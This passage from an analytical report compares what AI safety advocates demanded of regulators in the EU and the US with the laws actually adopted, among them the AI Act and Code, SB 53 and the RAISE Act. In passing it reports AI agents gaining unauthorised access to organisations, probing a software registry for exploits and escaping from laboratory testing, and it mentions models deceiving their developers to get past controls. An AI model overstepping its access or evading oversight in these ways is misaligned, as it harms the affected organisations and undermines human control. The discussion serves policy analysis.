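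The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. If a company does not reply, the Commission can ask again, and a company that ignores the second request risks a fine.

In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, and the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests, so she may well have been describing the same letters.

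The Office had said it would use its formal powers if dialogue did not produce enough, and it did so three weeks after receiving them, starting with the mildest. This was only a first step for advocates who wanted it to evaluate or restrict models, though a regulator that wants to win in court needs documents before it can do much else.

#### Incidents that nobody reported

The breach also exposed a weakness in the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which is vague about how serious an incident must be. In September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Henning, 2026) reports, citing a Commission spokesperson,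 that OpenAI had sent the Office no incident report. OpenAI had also not reported an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

If the agents did only what OpenAI says, there may have been nothing serious to report. But the company holds the evidence and makes that judgement first, so the Office may never hear about incidents it would have judged differently. In this case outsiders had to find the evidence. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously.

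The Act's exclusion of models that a company uses only for research and development before release may leave a larger gap, since companies run their most dangerous tests at that stage. In Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch concluded that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar future incidents might fall outside the duty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

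There is also a good argument that the Act covers a model before it has any customers. The duties in Article 55 extend to a model's development, and providers must notify the Commission of large models in advance. Those duties would make little sense if the Act applied only once a model had a customer. But a company could reply that they apply only to models it intends to sell, and that it never meant to sell the one that escaped.

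FLI's April proposals would not have solved the problem of a model escaping from a laboratory, because Uuk had concentrated on the Commission's access to models and its power to act against those already on sale. That would take something closer to FLI's 2023 proposal that developers tell the AI Office about systems still in development. Lawmakers adopted a version of that idea for the largest models, but left unclear what the Office can do if one of them causes harm before release.

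## What the same advocates asked for in the United States, 2023 to 2026

The Hugging Face breach raised the question of what a regulator can do about a model that causes harm before its developer releases it. A 2023 paper had discussed one answer, which was to require a government licence to develop the most dangerous models as well as to sell them. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, later helped write the Code as a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. The Code does not require such a licence.

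Several of the same people and organisations worked in both Brussels and the United States between 2023 and 2026, so their demands in the two places can be compared. If advocates fit their demands to local politics, they should have asked for heavier rules in Brussels.

### Licences to release and to develop

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described several ways to make developers follow safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they thought would probably be insufficient. A stronger option was a regulator that could demand information, publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest was a licence, which would require a company to show that it had met the standards before releasing a model widely, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it.

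They doubted that a licence for release would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release and its developer may already be using it internally. They suggested that the government might license development too. They pointed out that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and that most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

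The paper proposed licences only for the highest-risk activities and suggested that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. It warned that officials might lack expertise and that rules written too early would become outdated. It also acknowledged that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead, an awkward point because its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Gillian Hadfield, who had helped to design regulatory markets, was also listed as an author, though a note explained that being listed did not imply agreement with every claim.

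The Code includes versions of all four minimum standards that Anderljung's paper proposed: thorough risk assessment, outside scrutiny, set rules for deciding whether to release a model, and monitoring after release. The AI Act adds fines and the power to withdraw a model. Anderljung therefore helped to write European rules of the intermediate strictness that his paper had considered suitable until the risks grew. He could not have added a licence requirement to the Code, because the Act has none.

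His paper also influenced demands in Europe. RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, cited the paper's definition of frontier models in a position paper for the EU negotiations. RCG wanted a legally independent AI Office that would assess large-scale risks itself.

### The Future of Life Institute in Washington

The Future of Life Institute released its fullest American programme, *Turning Vision into Action*, in June 2024, a month after four senators from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy. The institute's US policy team complained that the senators had left too much to committees, and proposed rules that Congress could turn into law.

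Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would need a licence to release them, and would have to prove that each system was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Auditors employed or accredited by the government would examine each system and could forbid its release. A new federal authority, perhaps starting inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce, would oversee the scheme.

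A year earlier, Brakel and Uuk had asked EU lawmakers for accredited auditors who would approve systems before deployment. The American team repeated that request and added the licence and the test of net benefit. FLI was therefore asking for more in Washington than it had in Brussels, at a time when the EU had nearly finished a binding law and Congress had passed no general AI law.

FLI took its computing threshold from the AI Act and said so. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used 10^26 operations, and FLI chose 10^25 to match the European figure. It also suggested other triggers, any one of which would be enough, such as 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion tokens of training data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Under the usual approximation, training it takes

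6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations,

about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. The Act would not presume that this model posed a systemic risk. Under FLI's American scheme, the number of parameters alone would have meant an independent audit and a licence.

For ordinary AI systems, FLI asked for less in Washington than in Brussels. Its US team wrote that existing regulators could reasonably oversee software that only does financial evaluation, perhaps with some changes to the rules. In Brussels, FLI had objected to letting companies decide whether their own credit-scoring software posed a significant risk. The two positions are compatible, because the EU was already writing new rules for credit scoring and Congress was not. Still, FLI did adapt its requests to Washington, though on harms outside the field's main interest. For the most dangerous models, it asked for more in Washington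 than in Brussels.

### Liability in Washington and in Brussels

FLI also wanted American courts to apply strict liability to the most advanced systems. Under strict liability, unlike negligence, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. FLI argued that nobody can anticipate all the risks of the most advanced systems, so reasonable care cannot remove them. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer disproved it. If several companies shared responsibility, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

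A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1% prevents $20 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. A developer that expects victims to have trouble proving carelessness might not buy it. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $40 million a year in damages without the safeguard and $20 million with it, so buying it saves money. The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds everything the developer owns, which is the problem Soares's apocalypse insurance was meant to solve.

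FLI wanted liability in addition to a licence, auditors with a veto and a federal regulator. A defender of the inheritance claim could point to FLI's enthusiasm for liability, which is a market-friendly instrument, but a group that preferred lawsuits to officials would have proposed it as a replacement for the other measures.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The directive was milder than what FLI wanted from Congress, because victims would usually still have had to establish fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement.

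If safety advocates had preferred courts to regulators, they would have had good reason to campaign for this European proposal, but their most prominent European campaigns that year were about the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati did write about liability, but they expected American courts to punish companies that ignored the Code. In 2023 ControlAI had used liability as an argument for regulation, warning that exempting foundation models would leave small companies liable for harm caused by models they had merely built on. The evidence is thin, because liability was traditionally a subject for consumer groups, and the EU had also updated its product liability law to cover software. But it does not suggest that safety advocates saw lawsuits as the better way to control AI companies.

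### Arguments for a Republican administration

In March 2025, FLI sent the Trump administration its proposals for an AI action plan, written by Jason Van Beek, who had advised Republican Senate leader John Thune for 20 years. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) opened with the need to protect the presidency from an out-of-control AI or a "rival authority". Van Beek also wanted AI systems free of ideological agendas and a council of religious representatives co-led by the White House Faith Office. FLI would probably not have included any of this in a position paper for the European Parliament.

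Van Beek asked for a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control, including systems that can improve or copy themselves. He also wanted to ban models capable of superhuman persuasion. Every advanced system would need an off-switch that stops it automatically if it behaves dangerously, and only a person could turn it back on. The chips used for the most dangerous models would need a licence, renewed continually by exchanging signals with authorised servers. If a check failed or a chip left its approved area, the chip would stop working.

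His main recommendations omit two of FLI's demands from 2024, a licence for each model and a new federal regulator. FLI may have thought that a Republican administration would never create a new regulator. If so, it replaced the licence with a moratorium to adapt to a change of government within one country. FLI also routinely tailors its requests to their recipients. In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Bello (2024) wrote separate recommendations for the EU AI Office, the United States and China before the Paris summit of February 2025.

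Mark Brakel allows the most direct comparison, because he co-wrote FLI's European papers and also spoke about American policy. In an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025) accused companies including DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of distracting lawmakers with minor issues and of presenting regulation as surrender to China. He also criticised them for seeking federal rules that would override state laws. He told the AI community to demand that companies lobby in line with their public statements about safety, and he cited the failures to regulate tobacco and fossil fuels in time. His view had hardly changed since Brussels, where he had argued that the public could not rely on companies to police themselves.

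When President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, Future of Life Institute (FLI) president Anthony Aguirre called it an important step but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). FLI had made much the same argument in response to France, Germany and Italy in 2023.

### A pause, a prohibition and a treaty

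In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that outsiders be able to verify the pause, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Bengio signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, eighteen months before he started work on the Code. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal notes. The letter's threshold was therefore close to the one the EU later adopted, but the letter called for a halt to training above it, whereas the Act requires tests and reports.

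In October 2025, three months after the Commission published the Code, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, as a signatory. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) adds Bengio and Russell.

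Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since a prohibition that ends when developers can show that the technology is safe works much like a licence that the government refuses until the applicant meets the standard. But the statement doesn't specify a regulator, a penalty or a way to decide when scientists agree. That vagueness probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign. It also makes their signatures weak evidence of what they would accept in a law.

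At the same time, FLI published a US poll in which 73% of respondents supported robust regulation and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, and some of those he counted may have had no opinion. ControlAI had already used polling this way in Europe. During the 2023 negotiations, Euronews (2023) reported ControlAI's finding that more than two-thirds of European citizens wanted to regulate foundation models.

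#### MIRI's treaty

The most detailed prohibition comes from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that the United States and China would sign first. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations, and no country could allow one above 10^24. Heron, the invented model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, used forty times that limit, so the treaty would make its training illegal, while the EU requires its developer to test it carefully.

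Limits on hardware support the caps. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them running flat out manage 1.6 × 10^16. The time they need to reach each limit is:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week

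10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Someone with an unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule within days but would need about two years to train a forbidden model. Better algorithms would shorten that time by producing a more capable model with the same computation, so the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It allows work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

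Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run, and an international technical body could pause it. A country that broke the rules might face sanctions or have to give up chips. As a last resort, other countries could launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. MIRI bases much of this on nuclear treaties. Monitoring AI is harder than monitoring missiles, and Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the treaty in one step, and suggests they start with joint commitments and information sharing.

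MIRI has closer ties to the Extropians' mailing list than any other AI safety organisation. It now proposes an international body with a say over which computer science research is legal, a policy sharply at odds with the Extropian belief in spontaneous order. The proposal exempts narrow AI, as one would expect from people who oppose regulation except to prevent catastrophe.

#### ControlAI in three places

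ControlAI has campaigned in the EU, Britain and the United States, and asked for something different in each. In Brussels in 2023, it wanted the Act to cover foundation models. In Britain, it uses its *Campaign Statement* to urge the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the statement by 5 May 2026, including 32 from the devolved legislatures. ControlAI also had lawyers draft what it calls a "surgical" bill, which it gave to the prime minister's office. In the United States, it asks for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence.

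ControlAI therefore makes its most drastic request in Washington. The reason may be timing more than place, because its American campaign began in mid-2025, after the group had turned its attention to superintelligence. In Britain, it could also hold the government to an existing promise. Even so, its experience suggests that some American politicians will listen to people who want binding rules. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counted 279 lawmakers in all countries by March 2026.

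On its American page, ControlAI says it does not support policies that fail to address the risk of extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres and the deregulation of AI. No other safety group has come so close to saying that it cares only about catastrophe. But declining to campaign for a rule is different from opposing it, and ControlAI also rejects deregulation.

Some American politicians now want much the same thing. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a bill that would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Congress has not passed the bill.

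### The state laws

The laws American states have passed are much lighter. California's SB 53 became law in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Legislative staff called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no standard for the framework, so a company with lax methods complies if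 it describes them honestly and keeps to them. The maximum penalty, which California's attorney general enforces, is $1 million, according to the text of the law reproduced by the law firm Sidley. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million.

To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty to below $10 million and raised the revenue threshold above $100 million. The bill's sponsors included Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which both work on AI safety, and other safety groups supported it. These groups had backed the bill when it still required audits. Committee staff warned that some supporters might not have had time to reconsider after the last amendments, so some of those listed may not have been content with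 the final text.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about a company's internal use of its own models. It covers the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls, and the company must send the state a summary of them every three months or on another agreed schedule. It is still disputed whether the EU's rules cover a model that its developer never meant to sell. However, SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. The Hugging Face breach caused no deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

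New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

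The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is close to California's law but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious incident. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, to administer the law. Large developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file to operate in New York. This requirement resembles FLI's licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not how dangerous its models are. Victims cannot sue under the Act, but they keep whatever rights other laws give them.

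### The demands and the laws side by side

The table compares the demands with the rules that lawmakers adopted. "Left open" means that the advocates did not specify the point in that document or campaign.

| Demand or law | Binding? | Does it apply before release? | Who checks | Penalty | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Europe and Britain** | | | | | |
| FLI to EU lawmakers, July 2023 | Yes | Yes, certification | Accredited auditors and an independent AI Office | Fines under the Act | General-purpose systems sold in the EU |
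| ControlAI in the EU, late 2023 | Yes | Left open | Left open | Left open | Foundation models in the EU |
| ControlAI in Britain | Yes | Left open | Left open | Left open | The most powerful systems |
| AI Act and Code, as adopted | Act yes, Code voluntary | Yes, tests but no approval | The company, outside evaluators with exceptions, and the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations |
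| **United States and worldwide** | | | | | |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Only if labs do not act | Yes, stops training | Left open | Left open | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes | Yes, possibly before development | A regulator and outside experts | Fines or loss of licence | Highest-risk models |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2024 | Yes | Yes, licence | Government or accredited auditors with a veto | No release, strict liability | Any of several triggers, including 10^25 operations |
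| Van Beek for FLI, March 2025 | Yes | Yes, moratorium | Federal agencies | Disabled chips, fines for superhuman persuasion | Systems that could escape control, with some duties for all advanced AI |
| ControlAI in the US, from 2025 | Yes | Yes, bars development | Left open | Left open | Superintelligence, worldwide |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, bars development | Left open | Left open | Superintelligence, worldwide |
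| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, bars training above 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors and an international body | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort | Signatory countries, with action against others |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Publication at or before release | State offices receive reports, no required audit | Up to $1 million | Above 10^26 operations, main duties above $500 million revenue |
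| RAISE Act, 2026 | Yes | Publication at or before release | A state office, no required audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in California, for models in New York |

The strictest demands in the table are American or worldwide, though the strictest law is European. FLI wanted both the EU and the United States to require outside approval of dangerous models before release. EU lawmakers passed less than that, and Congress passed nothing of the kind. For FLI and ControlAI, the difference between Europe and America is mostly in what lawmakers were willing to pass.

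A sceptic could reply that advocates can demand more when nobody is about to act on their demands. Congress was not close to licensing AI models in 2024, so FLI could ask for a great deal without having to defend the details, whereas in Brussels it was proposing amendments to a real bill. SB 53 was also a real bill, and safety groups supported it even though it mainly requires disclosure. This is the best evidence that advocates adapted their demands, but the bill's sponsors were different organisations from FLI and ControlAI, and they had also asked for audits. They were working after California's governor had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, so the law they accepted reflects his position more than their own preferences.

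### Why advocates worked in Brussels

FLI chose the AI Act partly because it hoped that the first major AI law would influence others. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this kind of influence. Companies may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of their business, or other governments may copy the rules.

Some of the Code's duties could easily spread in this way. A developer that tests for the AI Office whether Heron can help someone make a pathogen has also tested the model it sells in Texas, and better security protects the model's weights everywhere. Other duties might not spread, because the company could release Heron later in Europe or apply extra safeguards only to European users.

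Effective altruists had doubts about this plan from the beginning. While the Act was still a proposal, someone who had spent much time on it asked in an online discussion for the strongest arguments that the work was pointless. One was that the EU could make its rules so costly that companies would leave its market. Another was that other countries might not copy the rules. Countries had copied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the EU had done little to cause that, and Commission staff were reportedly surprised when Indian and Japanese officials came to Brussels to discuss it.

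The contributor most feared that the rules would be empty, like cookie banners on websites. Developers would tick a box to confirm that their algorithm shared humanity's values, everyone would feel good, and the pressure for better rules would disappear. Another participant thought the proposal was already too weak and worried that the United States might copy a hollow version of it.

These people were talking to members of their own movement, so they had less reason to say what Brussels officials wanted to hear. The contributor reasoned somewhat like an economist and wanted every loss of freedom to innovate to bring a gain in safety, which a libertarian could agree with. But the good ideas this person feared losing included compulsory independent testing, and a committed opponent of regulation would have wanted those ideas dropped.

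American lawmakers have shown little sign so far of copying the EU. FLI borrowed the 10^25 threshold, but California and New York both chose 10^26. Their frameworks resemble the Code's, but both more likely drew on the companies' own frameworks. New York's legislators wrote in the RAISE Act that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

The hope for a Brussels effect also suggests that advocates may have gone to Brussels because it was open to demands they already had, rather than changing their demands to suit it. Advocates who want strict rules for American companies and cannot get them from Congress have good reason to go to a place that will pass them and has a market too large for those companies to ignore.

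### Anthropic

Anthropic has roots in the safety field, and its co-founder Jack Clark helped devise the idea of regulatory markets. By signing the Code in Europe, it committed to outside evaluation, subject to the Code's exceptions. It also supported California's SB 53, which in its final form only requires a company to say how it uses outside evaluators.

Adaptation predicts this pattern, but a company has simpler reasons for it. The AI Act binds Anthropic anyway, so signing the Code mainly reduces its paperwork, and SB 53 requires its large competitors to publish the kind of framework Anthropic already had. Brakel's complaint about AI companies' lobbying in Washington was aimed partly at Anthropic, so FLI, at least, did not regard it as an ally there. Counting Anthropic among the safety advocates would make them look more willing to accept light rules in America than the campaign groups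 have been.
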